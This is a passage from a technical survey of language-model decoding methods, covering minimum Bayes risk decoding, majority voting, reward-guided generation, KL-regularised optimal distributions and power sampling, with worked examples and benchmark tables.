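The test set had two human translations of each sentence, so one could be used to choose among the model's samples and the other to score the choice. Choosing the sample that BLEURT rated closest to one translation gave a score of 0.774 against the other. MBR decoding, which used neither translation to choose, scored 0.789. By this measure, comparing candidates with a thousand samples worked better than comparing them with one human translation, although the measure favours MBR decoding because BLEURT was also its utility function.

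Comparing samples with one another also offers some protection against errors in the metric. Freitag and colleagues also chose among the same samples with two metrics that use only the source sentence and the candidate. On a scale from 0 to 6, translators gave the two sets of choices 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for MBR decoding with BLEURT 0.2. Some of the choices had nothing to do with the source sentence. MBR decoding would have scored such an output low because such an output resembles few of the other samples.

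Translation systems still use the method. At the 2025 competition of the Conference on Machine Translation, Yin, Deguchi and colleagues (2025), in *NTTSU at WMT2025 General Translation Task*, used a version that accounts for the surrounding document. Zhang, Khater and colleagues (2025), in *SYSTRAN @ WMT 2025 General Translation Task*, combined the method with reranking of whole paragraphs. Shiroma (2025), in *SH at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task*, used it to choose among translations from several large language models.

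### Majority voting over final answers

For questions with a short final answer, the popular self-consistency method has the model write several solutions and returns the most common answer. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 if two solutions end in the same answer and 0 otherwise. A solution's expected utility is then the total probability of all solutions with the same answer, and the share of the written solutions that reach that answer estimates this total.

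Suppose a model is asked "What is 7 × 8?" Its most probable solution has a probability of 0.05 and is the only one that ends in 54. Thirty other solutions end in 56, each with a probability of 0.02. MAP decoding over whole solutions returns 54, but the vote favours 56 because the solutions that end in 56 have a total probability of 0.6.

Majority voting therefore also searches for a mode, that of the distribution over answers. It can't correct a model that usually reaches the wrong answer, because drawing more samples only makes that answer more likely to win. Bertsch and colleagues extend the mode-seeking view to other utilities. With ROUGE, for example, MBR decoding represents each output by its short word sequences and looks for the region where the model's outputs are most concentrated. On this view, MAP and MBR decoding differ in which outputs they count as the same.

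The equivalence helps explain an earlier finding that voting works better with sampled solutions than with beam search outputs. The votes estimate probabilities, and beam search outputs are a biased sample of the distribution.

MBR decoders normally return one of the sampled texts, but for some kinds of answer they can compute the best choice directly. If the answer is a number and the loss is squared error, the best choice is the mean of the sampled numbers, even if no sample contains it. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) applies this approach to a range of structured answers and finds that it outperforms choosing among the samples.

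### Following instructions

Requests to a chatbot rarely have a single answer to vote on. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) instead used a judge as the utility. This was Prometheus-2-7B, a language model trained to grade answers from 1 to 5, with or without a reference answer. For each prompt, they drew 30 answers at a temperature of 0.3 and had the judge grade each one with the others as references.

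They tested five Llama chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on two benchmarks, using GPT-4o as the judge for both. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often the judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's, with a correction for length. On MT-Bench, the judge grades answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change from greedy search. BERTScore, one of the utilities, measures similarity between the vector representations of words.

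| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, percentage points | MT-Bench, points |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | −0.50 | −0.09 |
| MBR with ROUGE | +1.33 | +0.11 |
| MBR with BERTScore | +1.50 | +0.08 |
| Best-of-N with Prometheus scores | +1.74 | +0.13 |
| MBR with Prometheus | +3.62 | +0.28 |

Searching for more probable answers made them slightly worse, while even choosing answers by simple word overlap with other samples improved them. Using the same judge to compare answers with each other improved them about twice as much as using it to grade each answer alone. However, MBR decoding needs about 900 judgements per prompt, while best-of-N needs 30. The gains were largest for writing tasks and smaller for mathematics and programming.

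Wu and colleagues also moved the extra computation from generation to training. They used MBR scores to pick preferred and rejected answers and trained models on these pairs with DPO. With greedy search, the trained Llama-2-13B gained 7.1 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the trained models generally matched the original models using MBR decoding.

Averaging also has a weakness on open-ended requests. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives the example of a customer whose Wi-Fi router keeps disconnecting. The prompt asks for either repair steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. MBR decoding with BLEURT chose an answer that mixed the two, because that answer was fairly similar to the answers of both kinds.

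A test of this problem used 3,000 sets of answers, each containing 25 answers of every kind, such as lists, tables and paragraphs. The answer that MBR decoding chose from the whole set was also its choice among answers of the same kind in 36.3% of cases with BERTScore as the utility and 48.3% with BLEURT.

One of their remedies ignores comparisons whose utility is below a threshold, so that answers of a different kind no longer affect the score. If the threshold were so high that only identical texts counted, the method would become MAP decoding. On the single-turn part of MT-Bench, the remedy raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0%, as judged by a small model. The benchmark has only 80 prompts, so the gain amounts to 11 of them. The remedy slightly lowered results on multi-turn conversations and on AlpacaEval. The evidence for it is therefore weaker than the evidence that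 MBR decoding favours compromises.

### Dependence on the model and the utility

More samples bring the estimate closer to μ(h), but a high μ(h) means little if the model's distribution is poor or the utility measures the wrong thing. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, put this into a formula. They define regret as the difference between the expected utility of the best possible output and that of the chosen one, when the correct answers come from people and not from the model. For utilities between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

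regret ≤ 3 √(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n) √(d log d) + 2W.

Here n is the number of samples. The proof assumes that each text has a d-dimensional vector and that the utility of two texts is the inner product of their vectors. W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the human one, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move between texts to turn one distribution into the other. Texts with similar utilities count as close together.

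The first term shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. More samples don't shrink the last term, because samples from a model can't show how the model differs from people. An error in the utility adds another term that sampling can't remove.

The bound is better for showing how the error shrinks than for estimating its size. With 768 dimensions, a common size for text vectors, and 1,000 samples, the middle term alone is about 2.6, although regret can't exceed 1. The proof also assumes that the best possible output is among the candidates, which is unlikely in a small sample. Some leading translation metrics, including COMET, don't satisfy the assumption about inner products.

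Ichihara and colleagues derive a similar bound for a sampled version of MAP decoding, which returns the most frequent of n samples:

regret ≤ 6 √(log(1/δ)/n) + 2W.

The square-root term in the bound for MAP decoding is twice as large as the one for MBR decoding, so the MBR bound is lower once n is large enough. With δ = 0.1, that takes about 350 samples in 4 dimensions but about 320,000 in 768. Even then, the comparison is weak evidence for MBR decoding, because the regret for MAP decoding is a difference in probability, not utility, and a lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower error.

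Experiments give more direct evidence that the model matters. Freitag and colleagues repeated their English–German test with a model a quarter of the size. On the scale from 0 to 6, translators rated its beam search outputs 4.31 and its MBR outputs only 3.55, although MBR decoding had raised the BLEURT score slightly. When they used one model for the candidates and the other for the pseudo-references, weak candidates lowered BLEURT more than weak pseudo-references did. The score was 79.0 when the large model produced both, 76.2 when the small model produced the pseudo-references, and 73.0 when the small model produced the candidates.

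The choice of utility matters as much, because MBR decoding tends to improve the metric it uses as its utility more than any other. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for five metrics in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*.

### Using several models

One way to rely less on a single model is to average over several. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, start from the fact that the training data never determine a model's weights exactly. They replace p(y | x) in the MBR formula with its average over a distribution q of plausible weights θ:

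p(y | x) = E_{θ∼q} [p_θ(y | x)].

In practice, the decoder draws samples from several models, pools them and applies MBR decoding to the pool. With M models and H samples from each, that takes (M × H)² comparisons. Comparing each candidate only with samples from its own model reduces the number to M × H².

The benefit depended on how different the models were. For small German–English models trained from scratch, pooling samples from four separate training runs gave a BLEU score of 36.03, compared with 34.53 for one model with the same number of comparisons. Drawing four sets of weights from a single training run took much less computation but gave only 34.59. The single-run method worked better for an existing 2-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for English–German translation, raising BLEU from 19.73 to 20.89.

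Pooling requires only samples, so it also works with models whose probabilities are hidden from users. On another German–English test, combining three prompted language models raised BLEU to 29.12, from an average of 24.59 for a single model, but required nine times as many comparisons.

Daheim and colleagues also used expected utility to decide when a system should decline to answer. If all the samples disagree, even the best candidate has a low expected utility. Translation quality rose as the system limited its answers to inputs with higher expected utility. With a single model, this still worked on plain samples but failed on beam search outputs.

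### Changing the weight of each comparison

Standard MBR decoding gives each sample equal weight. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2023) instead removes duplicates and weights each pseudo-reference by its sequence probability. In the paper's example of five samples, a sentence with probability 0.3 appears twice, another with probability 0.1 appears twice, and a third with probability 0.1 appears once. Counting gives them weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, while normalizing their probabilities gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The second set matches the sentences' relative probabilities under the model, and its KL divergence from the model's distribution is lower, at 0.693 compared with 0.808.

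Jinnai and colleagues prove that no other weights on the same samples give a lower divergence. They report better results on translation, summarisation and image captioning, except where the model's samples were poor. But the method brings back the bias towards short outputs, so they correct for length. The advantage may also depend on the metric. In tests by Soetedjo and colleagues, with COMET as the utility and 256 samples, the two methods scored almost the same on COMET, at 83.16 and 83.12.

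In July 2026, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, generalised the weighting. They begin with the fact that some metrics, such as BLEU, give a different score when the candidate and the reference change places. Their version uses both directions. It rescales the table of utilities so that its entries behave like probabilities, and gives a candidate h the score

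Σ_j √( P(r_j | h)^α P(h)^β P(h | r_j)^γ P(r_j)^δ ),

where r_j is a pseudo-reference and the four exponents are adjustable weights. These probabilities come from the utilities and not from the language model. P(r_j), for instance, is high when a pseudo-reference resembles many candidates, so a larger δ reduces the influence of unusual samples.

Sakai and colleagues say that setting γ = δ = 1 and the other weights to 0 gives standard MBR decoding. Because the square root is inside the sum, exact equivalence requires γ = δ = 2. They also say that setting all four weights to 0 gives MAP decoding, but then every candidate gets the same score, so the ranking would have to come from elsewhere.

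They tried nine values for each weight on 12 translation test sets, with 256 samples per sentence. The best weights depended mainly on the metric. Raising α, which strengthens the reverse comparison, lowered quality with BLEU and chrF but raised it with BERTScore up to a point. Raising δ helped with BLEU and BERTScore. The patterns were similar in summarisation and image captioning, so weights chosen on one task may carry over to another.

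So far the method has been more useful for analysing metrics than for improving output. When Sakai and colleagues applied the best weights from the 2022 English–German test set to the 2023 one, the chrF score rose from 50.05 to 50.18.

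## Guiding generation with a reward model

A reward model scores each output on its own, without comparing it to other samples as MBR decoding does. A decoder can therefore add the reward to the log-probability, as it would a penalty, and can try to use the reward before the text is finished.

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which people have marked the answer they prefer. The model gives each answer a number, r(x, y), and training fits these numbers to the Bradley–Terry formula,

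P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function. A lead of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 3 to 95%. Only differences between answers to the same prompt matter, so a reward of 0 has no special meaning.

### Scoring finished outputs

Best-of-N by reward draws N samples from the model and returns the one with the highest reward. It doesn't require the model's probabilities or any further training of the model. If 5% of a model's answers are excellent and the reward model always scores them above the rest, the best of 32 samples is excellent about 81% of the time.

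The method is slow because the user waits until all N answers are complete, and it can't find an answer that the model almost never writes. As with a wider beam, a larger N also makes an answer that the reward model overrates more likely to be chosen. Scoring the text during generation could save much of the computation, since the decoder could abandon a bad answer after a few words.

### Scoring the text so far

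Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, proposed a simple way to do this. At every token, their decoder does the following.

1. It computes the next-token distribution and keeps the k most probable tokens.
2. It appends each of these tokens to the text so far, which produces k fragments.
3. The reward model scores each fragment as though it were a complete answer.
4. The decoder gives each token v the score log p(v | x, y₁…y_{t−1}) + w r(x, y₁…y_{t−1}v), where w is the weight of the reward.
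5. It appends the token with the highest score and starts again. In a second version, it draws the token at random from a softmax of the scores.

Suppose three tokens have log-probabilities of −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0, and the fragments that end in them have rewards of 0.1, 0.8 and 1.0. With w = 1.5, the scores are −0.35, 0 and −1.5, so the decoder takes the second token. With w = 0, it would take the first, as greedy search does.

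Khanov and colleagues tested the method on conversations that call for helpful and harmless replies, using a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with k = 10 and w = 1.5. The average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy search. This figure is weak evidence of better answers, because the same reward model both guided and scored them, and a percentage has no clear meaning on a scale without a natural zero. Better evidence comes from GPT-4, which rated the guided answers at least as good as the greedy ones in 64.33% of comparisons. The average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours tokens that score well immediately at the expense of the whole answer.

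### Why reward models misjudge fragments

The third step uses the reward model to score fragments of answers, which it was not trained to do. Its training loss compares only complete answers and doesn't depend on the scores of fragments. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a reward model can therefore fit the preference data perfectly and still give fragments arbitrary scores.

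In their extreme example, the reward is 0 for every incomplete answer and takes its proper value only at the last token. This reward model scores complete answers correctly, but at every earlier step it adds the same amount to each candidate token's score, so the decoder chooses every token except the last without guidance.

Real reward models are neural networks that generalise to some extent from complete answers to fragments. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) tested this on 50 prompts by correlating the reward of a partial answer with that of the finished one. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third, which the paper takes as evidence that partial rewards are reliable. But a fragment's reward is bound to agree with the complete answer's once the fragment contains most of the answer, and the correlation is weakest at the start, where a decoder makes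 the choices that shape everything after.

One remedy is to train the reward model on partial answers. Rashid and colleagues assume that if people prefer one answer to another, its first i tokens are also better than the other's, for every i. The reward of a partial answer then reflects how likely it is to become a preferred answer. On summaries of Reddit posts by a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a separate reward model gave average scores of −0.11 to top-k sampling, 1.57 to ARGS, 2.2 to best-of-10 and 2.36 to the decoder trained on partial answers. On dialogue generated with Llama-2-7B, however, best-of-10 scored much higher than that decoder, 0.17 compared with −0.88.

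Best-of-10 requires more computation than scoring ten tokens at every step. It adds nine times the computation needed for a single answer, whereas scoring tokens added 4.3 times with GPT-2 Large and only 0.47 times with Llama-2-7B, where the reward model was about a twentieth the size of the language model.

Other researchers define the score of a fragment differently. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) uses the reward of the best possible completion, while *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses the average reward of the completions. A fragment that could be completed well, but that the model nearly always completes badly, scores high under the first definition and low under the second.

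In mathematics, a decoder can instead wait until the end of a reasoning step and then check that step with a process reward model. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, trained such models for mathematics, tutoring and general questions. Guided decoding helped most where the rewards could be checked, while further training of the language model helped more with subjective qualities. For questions whose answers have no clear steps, Shen and colleagues still had to score partial answers with a reward model trained on complete ones.

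### Predicting the final reward

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced controlled decoding, which replaces the reward of a fragment with a value function V. The value of a fragment is the expected reward of the finished answer if the language model continues from the fragment by plain sampling. If 20% of the continuations earn a reward of 3 and the rest earn 0, the value is 0.6.

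A second network learns to estimate V. In one training method, the language model writes complete answers, the reward model scores them, and the network learns to predict each answer's final reward from every fragment of it. The same fragment can lead to answers with different rewards, so the best prediction is their average. The other method trains the network so that its value for each fragment equals the average value one token later, weighted by the next-token probabilities.

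The decoder can use the value function V in two ways. It can multiply each next-token probability by exp(λV), where λ sets the strength of the guidance, and rescale the results to sum to 1. It can also generate in blocks, drawing K continuations of M tokens each, keeping the one with the highest value, and continuing from there. If M is as long as the whole answer, this second method is the same as best-of-K.

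Mudgal and colleagues tested both methods on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. When the reward was the length of the reply, block-by-block decoding with 6 continuations did about as well as best-of-50. When the reward was helpfulness and harmlessness, block-by-block decoding clearly improved the replies but did not match best-of-K, and token-by-token decoding helped little. Longer blocks worked better than shorter ones. This is probably because helpfulness is hard to predict. The value functions matched people's preferences between complete answers about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

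### The best trade-off between reward and divergence

All these methods try to raise the reward without leaving the range of texts that the model normally writes. KL divergence makes this precise. For a new distribution q and the model's distribution p, it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_y q(y | x) log [q(y | x) / p(y | x)].

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In the example with 49 outputs, dropping the empty output and spreading the probability evenly over the 48 paraphrases gives a divergence of log(1/0.96), or about 0.04. Always returning the same paraphrase gives log(1/0.02), or about 3.9. Removing a rare bad output therefore produces much less divergence than removing all variety.

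Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually looks for the distribution q that maximises

J(q) = Σ_y q(y | x) r(x, y) − β KL(q ‖ p),

where β is the price of divergence. The best q has a simple form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) discuss in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also gives, takes four steps.

1. Define q*(y | x) = p(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ_y p(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) makes the probabilities sum to 1.
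2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = β log [q*(y | x)/p(y | x)] + β log Z.
3. Substitute this into J(q). The terms in log p cancel, which leaves J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ q*).
4. The first term does not depend on q. The second is largest when the divergence is 0, which happens only if q = q*.

The optimum therefore multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. A large β leaves the model almost unchanged, and a β close to 0 moves nearly all the probability to the output with the highest reward. Without the penalty, the optimum would put all its probability there, even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues consider this collapse a flaw in the objective when the model should write varied text, but they grant that a user who wants one translation or summary may care only about the best output.

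They also separate the choice of q* from the method for sampling from it. Decoding can fail because q* is a poor target, which is similar to having the wrong objective, or because the decoder's outputs don't follow q*, which is similar to a search error.

Rejection sampling draws from q* exactly if the highest possible reward, r_max, is known. The decoder draws an output from the model, keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), and otherwise draws another. In practice r_max is unknown, so *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) replaces it with a fixed threshold.

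Best-of-N by reward doesn't use β, but it comes close to the same trade-off between reward and divergence from the model. Its divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for N = 10 and 2.9 for N = 50. No method can achieve more reward than q* at the same divergence, yet *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) notes that best-of-N often does better in practice than elaborate training that targets q* directly. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N reaches the optimum in the limit.

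Sampling from q* one token at a time is harder. The correct factor for a token is the average of exp(r/β) over all its possible continuations, and there are far too many to list. Controlled decoding instead uses the exponential of the average reward, which can give a different result. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 2, while another leads to 0 or 4 equally often. Both have an average reward of 2, so at β = 1 controlled decoding multiplies both tokens' probabilities by e², or about 7.4, but the correct factor for the second token is (1 + e⁴)/2, or about 27.8.

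### Reward-guided search as regularised MAP decoding

The mode of q* follows from its logarithm,

log q*(y | x) = log p(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z.

Since Z is the same for every output, the mode is

ŷ = argmax over y of [log p(y | x) + r(x, y)/β].

This is regularised MAP decoding with λ = 1/β and penalty R(y) = −r(x, y). If training has reached the optimum, searching for the mode of the reward-tuned model is therefore equivalent to maximising the original model's log-probability plus r(x, y)/β. Yoshida and colleagues' conditional beam search has the same form, with the logarithm of a classifier's probability in place of r/β.

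Suppose output A has a log-probability of −4 and a reward of 0, B has −6 and 2, and C has −9 and 2.5. Under q*, A is more probable than B if −4 > −6 + 2/β, or β > 1. B is more probable than C if −6 + 2/β > −9 + 2.5/β, or β > 1/6. The mode is therefore A when β is above 1, B when it is between 1/6 and 1, and C when it is below 1/6. The last column of the table gives the chance of drawing each output from q* if these were the only three outputs.

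| β | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Mode | Chance of drawing A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | −5 | −7.75 | A | 72%, 26%, 2% |
| 0.5 | −4 | −2 | −4 | B | 11%, 79%, 11% |
| 0.1 | −4 | 14 | 16 | C | 0%, 12%, 88% |

Maximising the reward alone returns C whatever the value of β. But C is 20 times less probable than B, and its reward lead of 0.5 means people would prefer it only 62% of the time.

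Sampling from q* and searching for its mode give results that differ more when there are many good outputs. If each paraphrase in the earlier example of 49 outputs has a reward of 1 and the empty output has a reward of 0, then at β = 2 each paraphrase has a weight of 0.02 × e^0.5, or 0.033. The empty output is still the mode, with a weight of 0.04, but a sample from q* is a paraphrase 97.5% of the time.

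Long outputs make this worse. If a good answer has a log-probability of −200 and a blank one has −8, the good answer needs a reward lead of 192β to become the mode. At β = 0.1 that lead is 19.2, which under the Bradley–Terry model means people would prefer the good answer about 200 million times for every time they preferred the blank. Few reward models produce gaps that large, so an exact search for the mode of q* could still return a blank. Reward-guided decoders avoid this partly because they search only among samples or a few probable tokens.

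Adding log-probability to the reward may not help if the candidates are already samples from the model. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) added a KL penalty with weight β to reward-based best-of-N. For a decoder that always returns y, the KL divergence from the model is −log p(y | x), so the penalty is equivalent to adding β log p(y | x) to the reward. In most cases, this was no better than plain best-of-N.

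Jinnai and colleagues give two reasons. The penalty varies widely, from 627 to 5,870 among 128 answers to one question about Broadway actors, and it treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as unrelated outputs. Adding each candidate's average similarity to the other samples to its reward worked better. This combination of best-of-N and MBR decoding beat both methods in a wide range of settings, as judged by a stronger reward model. The weak reward models used to choose the answers produced rankings that had a correlation of only 0.32 to 0.40 with the stronger model's. The experiment suggests that when a reward is unreliable, agreement with other samples is a better safeguard than sequence probability.

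Decoders that use beam search still use log-probability. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) applies the reward-tilted distribution to recommender systems that generate an item's identifying code piece by piece. A small scoring network assigns a reward to each candidate piece, given the earlier pieces, and the original generator stays unchanged.

### Decoding by the ratio of two models

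DPO can leave a rejected answer more probable than a preferred one, and the formula for q* shows that even perfect preference training can do so. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, a paper first released in September 2025, compare two answers under the optimum:

log [q*(y₁ | x)/q*(y₂ | x)] = log [p(y₁ | x)/p(y₂ | x)] + [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]/β.

If the starting model favours y₂ strongly enough, the first term outweighs the second. In the table above, A remains the most probable output at β = 2, although both other outputs have higher rewards. The starting model favours A, and the KL penalty keeps the tuned model close to it, so this result does not require an error in the reward model or the training.

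Their decoder removes this inheritance by dividing by p(y | x). The ratio q*(y | x)/p(y | x) equals exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z, so it ranks answers by reward alone. The decoder needs a model tuned with DPO and the same model before tuning. At each token, it does the following:

1. It computes the next-token probabilities of both models.
2. It discards every token whose probability under the tuned model is less than a tenth of the highest one.
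3. Among the remaining tokens, it picks the one whose probability has grown by the largest factor.

Suppose the tuned model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.02, and the starting model gives them 0.55, 0.15 and 0.004. The ratios of tuned to starting probability are 0.91, 2 and 5. The decoder excludes the third token because its tuned probability is below the limit of 0.05, then picks the second because it has the higher ratio of the remaining two. Greedy search would pick the first. Without the limit, the decoder would favor tokens whose probability had risen from almost nothing over ordinary words that both models expect.

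Berdoz and colleagues tested the method with four Llama and Qwen models and six preference datasets. It had the highest average reward in every combination. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the Skywork dataset, with an outside reward model scoring the outputs.

| Decoder | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Greedy search, before DPO | 13.25 |
| Greedy search, after DPO | 13.64 |
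| Best-of-2 by reward, after DPO | 14.15 |
| Emulated fine-tuning | 15.57 |
| Alignment-aware decoding | 19.27 |

Emulated fine-tuning also uses the ratio, but adds its logarithm, with a weight of 4, to the log-probability of the starting model, so it falls between the tuned model and the ratio alone. On two of the three datasets where the researchers tried larger values of N, even best-of-50 scored lower than alignment-aware decoding. On Skywork, best-of-4 matched alignment-aware decoding but used about twice the computation.

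People also preferred the new method, though by a smaller margin in the most important comparison, with greedy search on the tuned model. In 502 judgements by 40 raters of answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it won 58.7% of comparisons with greedy search and 73.5% of those with best-of-2. The raters therefore liked best-of-2 less than greedy search, although the reward model had scored best-of-2 higher. Given this disagreement, large gains in reward may not mean equally large gains in human preference.

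With the smallest Qwen model and one of the datasets, GPT-4 preferred greedy search on the DPO-tuned model to Berdoz and colleagues' decoder in 56% of comparisons. Results were mixed for models tuned with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. They attribute this to PPO not preserving the gap between the tuned and starting models, which their decoder relies on. The decoder also has to run both models at every token, and developers don't always release the starting model.

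### Tilting a frozen model

Energy-based decoding, from May 2026, keeps the starting model's preferences and samples from q* without any tuning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation*, designed it for base models, which often continue a question as if it were part of a document instead of answering it. The energy of an output is −log p(y | x) − r(x, y)/β, so outputs with low energy are probable, have a high reward, or both. (The paper writes β for what is 1/β here.)

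The decoder uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose normalising constant is unknown.

1. Draw four answers from the model and score them with a reward model. Express rewards in standard deviations from the mean of the four, and start with the best answer.
2. Divide the current answer into 12 blocks and choose a boundary at random. Keep the text before it and let the model rewrite the rest.
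3. Accept the new answer if its reward is at least as high. If its reward is lower by d standard deviations, accept it with probability exp(−3.5d), and otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until there have been 12 rewrites, then return the current answer.

A rewrite that is half a standard deviation worse has a 17% chance of being accepted, so the decoder can leave an answer that no single rewrite would improve. Log-probability does not appear in the third step because the model itself proposes the rewrites. It already proposes probable texts more often, which cancels the log-probability term.

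The cancellation is exact only if the choice of boundary doesn't depend on the answer. In the published algorithm, the boundaries move when a rewrite changes the answer's length, so the decoder may be unable to reverse a step. Twelve rewrites are also too few to guarantee a sample from q*, particularly when the decoder starts from the best of four.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with direct decoding and with power sampling, which sharpens the model's own distribution and uses no reward.

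| Model and benchmark | Direct decoding | Power sampling | Energy-based decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8.8 | 29.2 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 55.8% | 66.4% | 72.0% |

The reward made the most difference on open-ended requests. On a writing benchmark, energy-based decoding raised the scores of all five models in the study, while power sampling lowered them. On science, mathematics and programming questions, Qwen3-8B-Base took an average of 12 seconds with direct decoding, 128 with energy-based decoding and 477 with power sampling. The size of the reward model made little difference on MATH500, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% with a reward model of 0.6 billion parameters and 72.2% with one of 8 billion.

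The main comparison leaves out best-of-N with the same reward model, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from sampling q*. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of initial answers between 1 and 25, accuracy was highest at 25, which suggests that simply selecting among answers contributes a good deal. Some of the improvement also comes from formatting. Llama-3-8B put its final answer in the required box for 3.2% of mathematics problems with direct decoding and 28.5% with the new method, but its accuracy rose only from 1.6% to 4.2%. In the same analysis of format, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose only from 62.8% to 64.8%, much less than in the main results.

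### Fewer invented objects in image captions

Rewards can also target a specific fault. Models that describe pictures often mention objects that aren't there, and *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to detect this. A second reward estimates how many of the objects in the picture the caption mentions. The decoder draws 30 candidates for the next sentence, appends the one with the highest weighted sum of the two rewards, and repeats. It scores whole sentences because a reward model may give a low score to a good caption that breaks off mid-word.

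The results below are for LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, on photographs from the COCO dataset.

| Decoder | Mentioned objects that were invented | Objects in the picture that were mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 15.05% | 81.30% |
| Beam search, width 30 | 15.68% | 81.62% |
| Guided by the first reward only | 4.53% | 76.04% |
| Guided by both rewards equally | 5.34% | 78.63% |
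| Guided by the second reward only | 24.20% | 85.23% |

Beam search and reward guidance both took about 15 seconds per caption, but beam search's more probable captions were no more accurate. Scoring each sentence also used samples more efficiently than scoring complete captions. With 5 candidates per sentence, the guided decoder invented fewer objects than choosing the highest-reward caption out of 30. Reward guidance helped less with Llama 3.2 Vision, a newer model whose developers had already tuned it on human preferences. Guidance by the first reward lowered that model's share of invented objects from 5.82% to 4.38%, and Mañas and colleagues did not have to retrain the reward model.

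## The case that likelier sequences reason better: sampling from the power distribution

Most of the evidence against high-probability outputs comes from translation and open-ended writing. For mathematics and programming, several teams have argued since late 2025 that outputs with a high sequence probability tend to contain better reasoning. They want decoders to favour such outputs more than plain sampling does, without always choosing the single most probable one.

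The idea grew out of a debate about reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, a training method that has greatly improved models' reasoning. If a problem counts as solved when any of many sampled answers is correct, base models often do as well as the trained ones, or better. This suggests that training mainly makes a model more likely to produce good reasoning it could already produce. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, add that the trained model's answers cluster where the base model's probabilities are highest. A decoder might then achieve a similar effect without training by making probable outputs even more probable.

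### A softened version of MAP decoding

The power distribution raises every sequence probability to a power α above 1 and rescales the results:

p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Z_α, where Z_α = Σ_y p(y | x)^α.

An output that was twice as probable as another becomes 2^α times as probable. At α = 1 nothing changes, and as α grows without bound, all the probability moves to the mode. In the example with 49 outputs, the empty output is twice as probable as each of the 48 paraphrases, so its probability becomes 2^α/(2^α + 48). This equals 4% at α = 1, 8% at α = 2, 25% at α = 4 and 84% at α = 8.

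*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) derives the power distribution from the previous section's KL-penalised objective J(q), using the model's own log-probability as the reward.

1. Set the reward to r(x, y) = β(α − 1) log p(y | x).
2. The best q is proportional to p(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), which is now p(y | x) × p(y | x)^(α−1) = p(y | x)^α. This is the power distribution.
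3. Substituting the reward into the objective gives J(q) = β Σ_y q(y | x) [α log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)].
4. Dividing by αβ does not change which q is best, and leaves Σ_y q(y | x) log p(y | x) + H(q)/α, where H(q) is the entropy of q.

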